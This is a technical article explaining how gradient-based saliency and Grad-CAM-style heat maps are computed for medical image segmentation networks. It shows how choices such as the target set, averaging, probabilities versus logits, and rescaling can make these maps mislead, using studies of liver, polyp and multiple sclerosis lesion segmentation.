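# Gradient-based saliency maps for medical image segmentation: what they show and how they mislead

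## Segmentation networks and the maps drawn from them

Medical image segmentation assigns a class, such as liver, tumour or background, to every pixel of a scan, or to every voxel (a pixel with depth) if the scan is 3D. The pixels of one class form a mask. Surgeons use masks to plan which part of an organ to remove, radiotherapists to aim the beam, and oncologists to follow a tumour's volume under treatment. Experts can trace masks by hand, but the work is slow and two experts often draw different outlines, so neural networks now do much of it.

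A saliency map is computed from such a network and gives each pixel of the scan a value for its supposed importance to a chosen output. It is usually shown as a heat map laid over the scan. Gradient-based maps get these values from derivatives. Researchers first built them for classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image, and later applied them to segmentation.

### How a network labels every pixel

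Much of medical segmentation still uses the U-Net and its variants. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed the U-Net to replace an older approach that classified each pixel separately, using a small patch of the image around it. That approach was slow, and larger patches gave the classifier more context but made location less precise. The U-Net, a network with two halves, processes the whole image at once.

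The encoder applies small 3 × 3 filters to the scan, sets negative results to zero (ReLU), and then halves the resolution by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Every round produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that show how strongly each filter responds at each location. Each time the resolution halves, the number of maps doubles and each cell depends on a larger area of the scan. The coarsest level is the bottleneck, where each cell reflects a large area of the scan but gives only a rough position. The decoder then doubles the resolution at each step until the output has a value for each pixel.

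Shrinking the feature maps destroys the fine detail that an outline needs. Skip connections restore it by copying the encoder's feature maps to the decoder level of matching resolution. *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) cites an experiment in which a dense variant of the U-Net generalised better with these connections than without them. Skip connections also let a pixel of the scan affect the mask by several routes, through the bottleneck and around it.

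The design suits medicine because it works with few examples. Ronneberger and colleagues trained it on 30 electron microscope images of fruit fly nerve tissue for one task, and on 35 and 20 partly labelled microscope images for two others. They enlarged these sets by randomly warping the images.

The last layer gives each pixel one logit per class. A logit is a raw score and can be any number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

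$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(a_k(x))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(a_{k'}(x))}$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $x$. With the background logit at 0, a tumour logit of 2 gives a tumour probability of 0.88, a logit of 6 gives 0.998, and a logit of 8 gives 0.9997, so a large change in a logit can have almost no effect on the probability. Networks that segment a single structure often have just one logit per pixel and a sigmoid, which is the same calculation with the background logit fixed at zero.

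Most papers compare the predicted mask $P$ with an expert's reference mask $G$ using the Dice score, $2|P \cap G| / (|P| + |G|)$. If the expert marks 100 pixels as tumour, the network marks 80, and 72 pixels are in both masks, the Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80. Many papers also report the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either mask, here 72 / 108 = 0.67. Neither score measures how the network arrived at its mask. Two networks could draw the same outline from different evidence in the scan, and saliency maps are supposed to show which evidence each one used.

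### From a score back to the pixels

Training uses backpropagation, an algorithm that works backward through the layers and computes how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. With the weights held fixed, the same algorithm can continue past the first layer to the image and compute a derivative for each input pixel. If the derivative of a tumour logit with respect to a pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005.

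Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a saliency map for image classifiers. They started from a linear model, $S(I) = w^T I + b$, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like linear. But close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

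$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The plain gradient map shows the absolute value of this derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the channels for colour images. Computing it takes one backward pass. The map describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it cannot show how the score would change if, say, the whole tumour were absent.

Plain gradient maps also look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed an image by amounts too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives at a single pixel varied widely, although the classifier kept giving the right label. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Noise at 10–20% of the image's intensity range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies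 made little visible difference. They tested the method on classifiers and judged the maps by eye, noting that no ground truth exists for comparison.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) sought cleaner maps by altering backpropagation, a method called guided backpropagation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) defines the method as setting a unit's value to zero during the backward pass if the unit had a negative activation on the forward pass or a negative contribution on the backward pass. The resulting maps no longer show the true derivative of the score. When Smilkov and colleagues compared methods, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it tended to fail on images with a uniform background and was the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same image.

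Integrated gradients deals with a different trouble, saturation. Once a feature has pushed a score up to a plateau, small changes to it do nothing and its derivative is near zero, however much the score owes to it. The method therefore starts from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, fades the real image $x$ in, and adds up the derivatives along the way. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, give the value for pixel $i$ as

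$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output under study. The factor in front has an awkward side effect. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a value of exactly zero, so with a black baseline the blackest parts of a CT slice, such as air, can never light up.

Grad-CAM computes gradients back only as far as one inner layer of the network. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the chosen score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive values. The layer's grid is usually much coarser than the scan, so software then enlarges the result to the scan's size.

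### Three things called an attention map

Clinical papers use "attention map" for any of three computations, and readers often have to check the methods section to learn which one was used.

| | What the numbers are | Does someone have to choose an output first? | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Derivatives of a chosen score with respect to the input pixels | Yes | That of the scan |
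| Class activation map, such as Grad-CAM | Inner feature maps, weighted by gradients and added up | Yes | That of the inner layer, then enlarged |
| Attention weights | Numbers inside some networks that set how much one location draws on another | No | Depends on the layer |

An analyst can compute a gradient map or a Grad-CAM map for almost any trained network. Attention weights exist only in networks with a component that produces them, such as transformers. These weights are not derivatives; the component computes them for every scan as part of producing the output. Dagnaw and colleagues caution that attention weights, despite being part of the network's computation, may not reliably reflect how a model reaches its result, particularly in deeper layers, where they can spread almost evenly over the image.

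### What people want from the maps

Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) call their *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond* the first comprehensive survey of the subject. They describe a U-Net that labelled sky correctly mainly because of the trees next to it. An engineer looking for faults could not have learned this from the mask alone. Gipiškis et al. think explanation methods are most useful when the segmentation is wrong.

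A clinician who acts on a network's mask has to defend the decision to colleagues and to the patient, and a heat map seems to offer a reason for it. This use is in tension with finding faults in the network, because an engineer wants the map that exposes a problem, while anyone who wants to reassure a clinician will prefer the map that closely matches the organ.

Two papers from 2025 illustrate this way of working, but they share several authors, so they are not evidence of how common it is.

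Brunese, Rocca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Robust Deep Learning for Liver Segmentation Through U-Net Network*, trained one U-Net on 96 CT images of the liver and another on 262 from a second public collection. They tested each network on 20 images from its own collection and 20 from the other. Three of the four experiments gave Dice scores of 0.788, 0.857 and 0.888. For the fourth, they report 0.85 for both Dice and IoU, which would require nearly every test image to score either 0 or 1. The Dice figure is probably an error, since their summary gives a top Dice score of 0.92, which would fit an IoU of 0.85.

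For each experiment they show four scans with Grad-CAM heat maps, and read the maps by eye as the network's "attention" or "focus". "Attention" is a metaphor here, since they chose residual connections (a kind of shortcut between layers) instead of attention gates, and describe no component that computes attention weights. When the mask is good and the heat sits on the liver, they take the heat to explain the good mask, and when the mask is bad they look for heat elsewhere. In the fourth experiment, they use heat that spreads beyond the target to explain two masks that came out too small and two that came out too large. Because this explanation fits opposite errors equally well, it doesn't explain much. They also cite the first example of the first experiment as over-segmentation and, a few paragraphs later, as under-segmentation, with the heat map as supporting evidence both times. They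 report no experiment that altered the highlighted regions to see whether the mask changed.

Santone, Cesarelli and Mercaldo (2025), in *A Method for Polyp Segmentation Through U-Net Network*, did much the same for colon polyps, using a public collection of 612 colonoscopy frames. The network reached a Dice score of 0.799 and an IoU of 0.665, very close to the worked example above. They computed Grad-CAM maps from the encoder's last feature maps. For each of the five examples they present, they conclude that the heat falls on or around the polyp and that the network is therefore using the right evidence. But they also say that the clinical impact of Grad-CAM "needs rigorous validation", and they propose user studies.

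The networks in both papers probably rely, at least in part, on the liver and the polyp. But inferring this from heat on the organ rests on an assumption that neither paper tests.

### One score or sixty-five thousand

A further problem with segmentation is choosing which output to differentiate. A classifier gives one score for the class in question, so the choice is obvious. The liver networks of Brunese and colleagues work on images of 256 × 256 pixels and produce one output per pixel. Each of these 65,536 outputs has its own gradient map.

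One can compute a saliency map for a single output pixel in the same way as for a classifier. But Gipiškis and colleagues point out that doing this for every pixel would leave a person with thousands of maps to inspect for one class in one image. They report that the most popular solution is to add up the class's logits over the pixels of interest and differentiate the sum. Someone has to choose these pixels, called the target set, and the finished heat map doesn't show which ones were chosen. The set could be all the pixels the network labelled as liver, the pixels an expert labelled as liver, only the edge, or one doubtful patch.

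Even a single paper can be inconsistent about which gradients it uses. Brunese and colleagues describe Grad-CAM in their introduction as using the gradients of a class score, but say in their methods that they used the gradients of the loss, the error measure minimized during training. The two could give different maps, because the loss compares the output with a reference mask, which a new patient's scan does not have.

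It is also unclear what a good map for a segmentation network would look like. A classifier outputs only a label, so a map at least adds a location. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to find objects with a network trained on labels alone, and missed in 46.4% of cases on a 2013 benchmark, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. A segmentation network already gives the location in its mask, so a clinician learns very little from a heat map that simply covers the liver. Gipiškis and colleagues ask whether the map should cover the whole structure or only its boundary, and whether the most important pixels might properly lie outside the structure, but they leave both questions open. Most of these methods, they note, explain one image at a time, so even a convincing map does not explain the next patient's scan. In 2024 they knew of no work on how such methods fail on segmentation in particular,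 and all the criticisms they could cite came from work on classifiers.

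## Which output a gradient map explains

Researchers can combine the outputs in a target set in several ways to get the single number that a gradient map explains. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) uses a function such as the mean or the median of a class's outputs. For the more common sum of a class's logits $a_j$ over a target set $T$, the score and its derivatives are

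$$S_T = \sum_{j \in T} a_j, \qquad \frac{\partial S_T}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j \in T} \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the intensity of input pixel $i$. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the map for a target set is the sum of the maps for its output pixels. Computing this map takes only one backward pass for the whole set, but the separate maps cannot be recovered from it.

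### From one voxel to the whole scan

Suppose a network marks three lesions in a brain scan, and a radiologist doubts one of them.

If the target set is a single voxel in the middle of the doubtful lesion, the map shows where small changes to the scan would raise or lower the lesion score at that voxel. The map for the lesion's edge, a few voxels away, may look different. If the target set is the whole lesion, the map shows what affects the lesion's total score, which is probably what the radiologist wants to know. If the target set includes all three lesions, the radiologist can't tell whether heat beside the doubtful lesion belongs to that lesion or to its neighbour. Class activation maps also require choosing a target set, and *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) computes them for either a single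 pixel or a region.

The target set can also be the whole output, including every voxel that the network labelled as healthy. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025), a non-medical paper, averages the logits over the entire output on the grounds that this keeps the most information. That may do little harm in an image with one crack tip. But multiple sclerosis leaves many small lesions in the brain, and Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2026) found such maps confusing and hard to interpret in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*. The average number and size of lesions in their test scans imply that lesions fill roughly one voxel in 3,000, so nearly all the terms in the sum concern healthy tissue or the empty space around the head.

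The median is an even worse choice for small structures. Its gradient comes only from the voxel with the middle value, or from the middle two if the number of voxels is even. When lesions fill one voxel in 3,000, that voxel almost certainly lies outside them, so the map explains the output at an arbitrary background voxel.

### What adding, averaging and rescaling do to a map

Brightening an input pixel on the rim of a lesion can raise the lesion logit at the same location, with a derivative of +1, and lower the logit at the adjacent pixel, with a derivative of −1, because the adjacent pixel now looks darker by comparison. If both output pixels are in the target set, the input pixel gets a value of 1 − 1 = 0. This cancellation makes it look irrelevant on the map, although it strongly affects both outputs. Adding up absolute values would give 2, but that requires the derivative of each output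 pixel separately, which a single backward pass doesn't provide.

Averaging over the target set makes saliency values depend on lesion size. Suppose an input voxel affects just one output voxel of a lesion, with a derivative of 1. Its average is 1/10 = 0.1 in a lesion of 10 voxels and 1/1,000 = 0.001 in a lesion of 1,000. This doesn't distort comparisons within one map, because every value is divided by the same number, but it can lead someone comparing two lesions to conclude that the network responded more weakly to the large one. A plain sum gives 1 in both cases, but it inflates the values for large lesions when an input voxel affects many output voxels. An input voxel that affects every voxel of its lesion with a derivative of 1 would score 10 in the small lesion and 1,000 in the large one.

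A further choice is whether to differentiate logits or probabilities. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, allows either. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) uses probabilities, averaged over the pixels of a chosen mask. With a single logit $a$ per pixel, the probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, and the chain rule gives

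$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

At a logit of 0, the probability is 0.5, and the factor that multiplies the logit's gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At a logit of 8, the probability is 0.9997, and the factor is about 0.0003. Two input pixels that affect their logits equally have the same value in a map of logits, but in a map of probabilities their values differ by a factor of about 750 if one affects an output pixel with a logit of 0 and the other affects one with a logit of 8. The output pixels with logits near 0 mostly lie along the mask's border, so a map of probabilities will tend to highlight the border even if the network used the whole lesion.

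A gradient map of the probabilities may suit someone who wants to know what could shift the outline. Logits are the better choice for finding the evidence behind a confident detection, although they have a weakness when the network gives the background its own logit. An input pixel that raises the lesion and background logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, and so doesn't change the mask, but it still shows up in a map of the lesion logit.

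Researchers usually rescale a map just before displaying it. The crack-tip study normalises all its maps to a range from 0 to 1. If one map has a highest value of 2 and another has a highest value of 0.002, both then peak at 1 and show the same bright red spot. Spagnolo and colleagues computed a map for a patch of healthy white matter (the brain's wiring, where these lesions form), and its values ran from about −0.1 to 0.3. Maps made in the same way for two real lesions ran from about −1 to 2.5. If they had stretched each map to fill the colour scale, the healthy patch would have looked as bright as the lesions.

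Rescaling also moves the zero point of a map that has negative values. If −1 becomes 0 and 2.5 becomes 1, an input pixel with no effect gets a value of 0.29 and appears coloured.

### Polyps: one map for every positive pixel

An early attempt to explain a medical segmentation network used one map for everything the network had found. In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018) trained improved versions of two encoder–decoder networks, FCN-8 and SegNet, to separate polyps from the rest of the colon. They used 912 colonoscopy images from 36 patients. Their 2020 paper, *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, added a U-Net. On the 182 test images, FCN-8 reached an IoU of 0.587 for polyps, SegNet 0.522 and the U-Net 0.516.

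They made the maps with guided backpropagation because it gives clear pictures and is easy to apply. Their 2018 paper doesn't specify which output pixels they differentiated, or whether they used logits or probabilities. According to Spagnolo and colleagues, the 2018 paper combined all the positive predictions, so the target set was every pixel the network had labelled as polyp.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also estimated the networks' uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network. They left dropout on after training and ran the same image through the network several times (ten in the 2018 paper), with different units off each time. They used the standard deviation of each pixel's probability across these runs as its uncertainty. In the 2020 paper, they did the same for saliency maps by repeating guided backpropagation with dropout on and taking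 the standard deviation of the gradient at each input pixel. A pixel that is bright in one run and dark in the next is unreliable evidence, and an ordinary saliency map would not show this variation.

The 2018 paper shows two test images. In one, both networks outlined the polyp correctly, and their saliency maps highlighted its edges. FCN-8's map covered the entire top edge and SegNet's only the left edge. Wickstrøm and colleagues thought this might mean that FCN-8 had a deeper understanding of polyp shape, but that is a lot to conclude from one image. In the other image, both networks found the real polyp, but SegNet also marked one that didn't exist. SegNet's map highlighted ridges of the colon wall as well as the polyp.

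The target set contained the pixels of both the real polyp and the false one, so the heat on the ridges could in principle have come from either. SegNet may well have mistaken a ridge for a polyp, but the combined map can't confirm it. A separate map for each region would have shown which one produced the heat.

The edges are also open to doubt. If the maps explained probabilities, saturation alone would favour the border. Guided backpropagation also tends to trace edges in an image, and randomisation tests have since called into question how much those edges depend on what a network has learned. Wickstrøm and colleagues described their results as "still somewhat open to interpretation".

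The uncertainty estimates were easier to use. Where both networks were right, only the border of the polyp was uncertain, and physicians can't place that border exactly either. The false polyp lay on a long strip of high uncertainty along the colon wall. In the 2020 paper, wrong predictions were again more uncertain than correct ones. Each output pixel has its own uncertainty, so a doctor could use it as a warning without choosing a target set.

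### Multiple sclerosis: one map per lesion

Spagnolo and colleagues set out to explain one lesion at a time. They used 4,023 scans from 687 patients with multiple sclerosis at the University Hospital of Basel. The scans included two kinds of MRI image, FLAIR and MPRAGE. FLAIR suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain, and most lesions appear bright on it. On MPRAGE, some of the same lesions appear dark and others hardly show. Four clinicians corrected lesion masks that another network had drafted. The test set had 101 scans from 37 patients who were not in the training data.

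They trained a 3D U-Net, an nnU-Net (a U-Net that configures itself to the data) and a Swin UNETR (which uses a transformer as its encoder). The Dice scores were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66. They counted a connected group of voxels as one lesion if every voxel had a probability above 0.3 and the group had a volume of at least 5 mm³. More than a third of the lesions each network marked were false. They describe the errors of one network, whose false lesions were mostly in the folds of the brain's surface.

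For a lesion made up of the voxels $\Omega$, they started from SmoothGrad, with $N = 50$ noisy copies of the scan. Let $g^{(n)}_{ij}$ be the derivative of the logit at output voxel $j$ with respect to input voxel $i$ in the $n$-th copy. Their first formula averages over the copies and also over the $|\Omega|$ voxels of the lesion:

$$M^{\text{avg}}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{j \in \Omega} g^{(n)}_{ij} \right)$$

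This map suffers from dilution. An input voxel at one end of a large lesion has little effect on the logits at the other end, so large lesions get systematically lower values. To compare lesions, Spagnolo and colleagues replaced the average by a signed maximum:

$$M^{\text{max}}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g^{(n)}_{ij^*}, \qquad j^* = \underset{j \in \Omega}{\arg\max}\, \left|g^{(n)}_{ij}\right|$$

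For each input voxel and each noisy copy, they took the derivatives of all the lesion's logits and kept the one furthest from zero, with its sign. If the derivatives for an input voxel are 0.4, −0.9 and 0.1 on a lesion of three voxels, their average is −0.13 and their signed maximum is −0.9. In their example, a large lesion and a small one had similar ranges of values once they used the maximum.

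The signed maximum avoids cancellation by ignoring all but one derivative, so the map doesn't show whether a voxel with a value of −0.9 also raises the logit elsewhere in the lesion. It also takes far more computation. An average lesion in the test set has a volume of 93 mm³, or 93 voxels at this resolution, so it requires 93 × 50 = 4,650 gradient maps, compared with 50 backward passes for the averaged version. Big lesions probably still have some advantage, because the largest of 1,000 numbers will usually be larger than the largest of 10.

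They report the detailed results below for the U-Net only, using the signed maximum. On FLAIR, the positive values were concentrated inside the lesion and at its edge, and the negative values in the surrounding tissue. On MPRAGE, the pattern was reversed. For correctly detected lesions, the median positive value on FLAIR was 0.50 and the median negative value on MPRAGE was −0.20, after they discarded values between −0.1 and 0.1. They concluded that the network relied more on FLAIR, as clinicians do for white matter lesions. This is plausible, but the numbers measure how the logits respond to small changes in each image, not how well the network would perform if one of the two were missing.

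The reversed pattern also shows how a negative gradient can be misread. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), which uses signed gradient maps for blood vessels, takes a negative value to mean that the voxel pushes the prediction towards background. This reading fails on MPRAGE, where lesions are dark. The derivatives inside them are negative because brightening those voxels would lower the lesion score, so their current darkness supports a lesion prediction. A derivative gives the effect of changing a voxel's intensity, not the effect of its current intensity. Plain gradient maps that show absolute values avoid this mistake only because they omit the sign.

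In both kinds of image, the values fell to zero about 44 mm from the lesion and were close to zero in other lesions nearby, so the maps did separate one lesion from the next. The 44 mm distance may simply reflect the size of the cubes the network works on, which are 96 × 96 × 96 voxels. If an average lesion sits in the middle of such a cube, the nearest face is about 45 mm from the lesion's border, and anything beyond the cube can't affect the output.

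### A lesion on a black background

The gradient maps showed that the area around a lesion matters, but not how much of it the network needs, so Spagnolo and colleagues changed the scans to find out.

They first copied a clearly visible lesion to other places in the scans of 10 patients and ran the U-Net on the altered scans. When they put the lesion into healthy white matter, the U-Net detected it, and the saliency map resembled that of a real lesion. When they put it outside the skull, on the black background, the U-Net didn't detect it. The map then had a few positive peaks, but its values were negative or near zero over most of the lesion. Moving 3 mm of surrounding tissue along with the lesion produced higher peaks in the map, but the U-Net still missed the lesion.

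On FLAIR, the negative values around a real lesion mean that slightly darker surroundings would raise its score. Yet with the brain removed and only black around the lesion, the U-Net stopped detecting it. The derivatives were correct, but they describe small changes to a real scan. Removing the brain is a very large change, so the gradient map can't be relied on to predict its effect.

In a larger experiment, Spagnolo and colleagues tested each of the three networks on lesions of roughly average size (90 to 120 mm³) that it had correctly detected: 191 for the U-Net, 173 for the nnU-Net and 161 for the Swin UNETR. They set every voxel outside the lesion to zero and then restored the original tissue in steps, out to 35 mm. They counted a lesion as detected once at least one of its voxels had a probability above 0.3.

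The U-Net and the nnU-Net detected all their lesions once they had 7 mm of surrounding tissue, and their scores levelled off at 12 to 15 mm. The Swin UNETR needed 13 mm, and its scores levelled off beyond 15 mm. In an earlier version of the paper, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) tested only the U-Net, on 178 lesions, and also arrived at 7 mm.

These distances are for the most demanding lesion in each group. Scores varied most at 3 mm, where the networks already gave some lesions high scores but still missed others. The distances also depend on how the tissue is removed. A network may fail on a lesion set against a uniform background partly because the training data contain nothing like it. Spagnolo and colleagues suspect that the Swin UNETR is especially sensitive to such editing because it divides its input into tiles 8 mm wide.

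Even so, the experiment suggests that important pixels can properly lie outside the structure, at least for these networks. A map that covered only the lesion would leave out tissue that the networks needed, though it might look tidier to a clinician.

### Peak values as an error detector

Because the signed maximum makes lesions roughly comparable, Spagnolo and colleagues could test whether the maps for the network's mistakes differ from those for its correct detections. They took the highest and lowest value of each FLAIR map for four groups of volumes. A detection counted as true if it overlapped any part of a lesion an expert had marked. They also placed spheres of average lesion size at random where neither the experts nor the U-Net had marked anything.

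| U-Net, FLAIR | Number | Median highest value | Median lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detections | 3,050 | 1.997 | −0.639 |
| False detections | 1,818 | 1.630 | −0.522 |
| Missed lesions | 789 | 1.202 | −0.359 |
| Lesion-free spheres | 1,010 | 0.465 | −0.245 |

Every pair of groups differed significantly (p < 0.001), but with hundreds or thousands of maps in each group, even a modest shift is statistically significant. A radiologist has to judge one lesion at a time, so the amount of overlap between groups matters more. Spagnolo and colleagues acknowledge that the peak values alone could not separate the groups well enough.

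Lesion size and the network's confidence might also explain why the peaks differ. Spagnolo and colleagues think the false detections may be relatively small, and small lesions have fewer derivatives from which to take a maximum. Comparing true and false detections of the same size would show how much of the gap remains. The order of the groups is also roughly what one would expect from the network's own probabilities. Missed lesions are missed because their probabilities stayed too low, and the lesion-free spheres presumably had even lower ones. The peak of the map may be largely another measure of the network's confidence, which the network already outputs.

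Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI*, tried to build an error detector for the same U-Net. Using only the highest and lowest values, they could discard false detections, but they also lost so many true ones that the F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) did not improve. Changing the U-Net's probability threshold produced a similar trade-off.

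They then described each map by 93 numbers, such as the spread of its values and the texture of the pattern, and trained a logistic regression on about 21,000 maps to tell true detections from false ones. On the test set this worked better:

| | U-Net alone | With the error detector |
|---|---|---|
| True detections | 3,050 | 2,732 |
| False detections | 1,818 | 763 |
| Missed lesions | 789 | 1,107 |
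| Share of detections that are true | 63% | 78% |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The detector removed 1,055 false lesions and 318 real ones, or about one real lesion for every three false ones. The share of real lesions found fell from 79% to 71%. This might suit a researcher who wants a cleaner count of lesions across many patients. But a neurologist looking for new lesions in one patient might well prefer to dismiss ten false alarms per scan and keep the three real lesions that the detector would have removed.

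So the maps contain information about errors, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the gradients. Spagnolo and colleagues did not train the same kind of classifier on the FLAIR image, or on the network's probabilities around each lesion. Either might have worked as well with much less computation. They also tested only one network, on scans from one hospital, and note that nobody has investigated whether such maps are comparable between hospitals.

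The detector can't help with lesions that the network missed, because computing a map requires a target set of voxels and the network hasn't marked any for those lesions. Spagnolo and colleagues suggest that a neurologist could point out the location, or that an uncertainty map could be used to find candidates. If a neurologist has already found the lesion, the map can at best help explain why the network missed it.

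## Heat maps from inner layers and attention weights

The maps for polyps and multiple sclerosis lesions use derivatives with respect to the pixels of the scan. Grad-CAM instead uses derivatives with respect to a layer inside the network, and Vinogradova and colleagues adapted it to segmentation as Seg-Grad-CAM. Its maps show smooth blobs, which are easier to look at than the speckle of a plain gradient map. But the blobs come from a coarse grid and can cover places that had no influence on the output.

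### From Grad-CAM to Seg-Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains a class score $y$ using the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \ldots$ of one layer. If each feature map has $N$ cells and $A^k_u$ is the value of map $k$ at cell $u$, the heat at that cell is

$$L_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_u\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_v}$$

Every feature map gets a single weight $\alpha_k$, its average derivative, and the ReLU removes any evidence against the class.

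A segmentation network has no single $y$. Vinogradova and colleagues put $S_T$, the sum of the class's logits over a target set $T$, in its place:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \frac{\partial S_T}{\partial A^k_v}$$

The rest of the formula stays the same. Suppose a U-Net takes CT slices of 512 × 512 pixels and halves the resolution four times, which leaves a bottleneck of 32 × 32 cells with, say, 512 feature maps. To explain one kidney tumour in the predicted mask, the software goes through these steps:

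1. It runs the slice through the network and stores the 512 bottleneck maps and the logits.
2. It adds up the tumour logits of all the pixels in that tumour.
3. It runs backpropagation from this sum through the decoder and stops at the bottleneck. Each of the 1,024 cells in each feature map now has a derivative.
4. It averages the 1,024 derivatives of each feature map, which gives 512 weights.
5. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results into one 32 × 32 grid and sets negative cells to zero.
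6. It enlarges the grid 16 times in each direction and lays it over the slice.

In networks like the U-Net, step 3 means that derivatives taken at the bottleneck measure only what passes through it, so the heat map omits anything the skip connections carry around it. If the network finds the tumour's edge from fine texture that arrives by a skip connection, a bottleneck map will not reflect that texture.

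### How averaging moves the heat

Step 4 causes more trouble. For example, a bottleneck might have only four cells and a single feature map that responds to lesions. If a scan has one lesion in the first cell and another in the last, the feature map is (1, 0, 0, 1). If the target set is the first lesion, and only the first cell affects its logits, the derivatives are (1, 0, 0, 0).

Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a weight of 0.25, so the heat map is 0.25 × (1, 0, 0, 1) = (0.25, 0, 0, 0.25). After the software rescales the map to a maximum of 1, both lesions appear bright red, even though the second had no influence on the output under study. A radiologist could easily conclude that the network had compared the two.

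Multiplying each cell by its own derivative avoids this. The result is (1 × 1, 0 × 0, 0 × 0, 1 × 0) = (1, 0, 0, 0), which puts heat only on the first lesion.

Vinogradova and colleagues themselves noted that the heat map for a pixel can extend beyond its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect that pixel's output. When they made a map for a single road pixel in a street scene segmented by a U-Net, the heat covered similar pixels elsewhere in the picture. This happens because the chosen pixel determines only the weights, while the feature maps they multiply cover the whole image. They suggested restricting the heat map to the region that bears on the target set, but left this for later work.

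Elementwise multiplication came from work on classifiers. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed the formula

$$H_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_u}\, A^k_u\right)$$

They also proved that it is exact for one family of networks. If the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant:

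$$y = \sum_k \sum_u w^k_u A^k_u + b$$

The derivative with respect to each cell is then its weight $w^k_u$, and the product $w^k_u A^k_u$ is exactly what the cell adds to the score. Before the ReLU, the cells of a HiResCAM map add up to $y - b$.

The same algebra explains why the flaw in Grad-CAM can go unnoticed in classifiers. Many classifiers, including the ResNet and DenseNet families, average each feature map over the whole image before the final layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture at the last convolutional layer. In a segmentation network with a small target set, by contrast, a few cells near the target have large derivatives and most others have derivatives at or near zero.

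For their experiments on everyday photographs, Draelos and Carin therefore used two classifiers without the averaging step. They measured how far each heat map was from the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for all 20 object classes, as the proof guarantees, and Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, so the experiment mostly shows how much the two methods differ. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's heat larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Anyone choosing a method by eye for these networks would probably have chosen Grad-CAM, even though its maps misrepresented the locations the networks had used. In two examples from a chest CT classifier, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

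The proof doesn't carry over to a U-Net's bottleneck, because a whole decoder with many nonlinear steps lies between the bottleneck and the logits. Draelos and Carin say that neither method comes with a guarantee for such networks. At the bottleneck, the product of derivative and activation estimates how much the score would fall if the cell's value dropped to zero, assuming the derivative stayed constant. It still correctly gives no heat to a cell that can't affect the target, because that cell's derivative is zero. Only experiments can show whether it ranks the other cells better. In a transformer that classifies breast MRI, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured lower faithfulness for HiResCAM than for Grad-CAM (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026).

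### Two repairs for segmentation

Two groups brought elementwise multiplication to segmentation at about the same time. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, made the amount of averaging adjustable:

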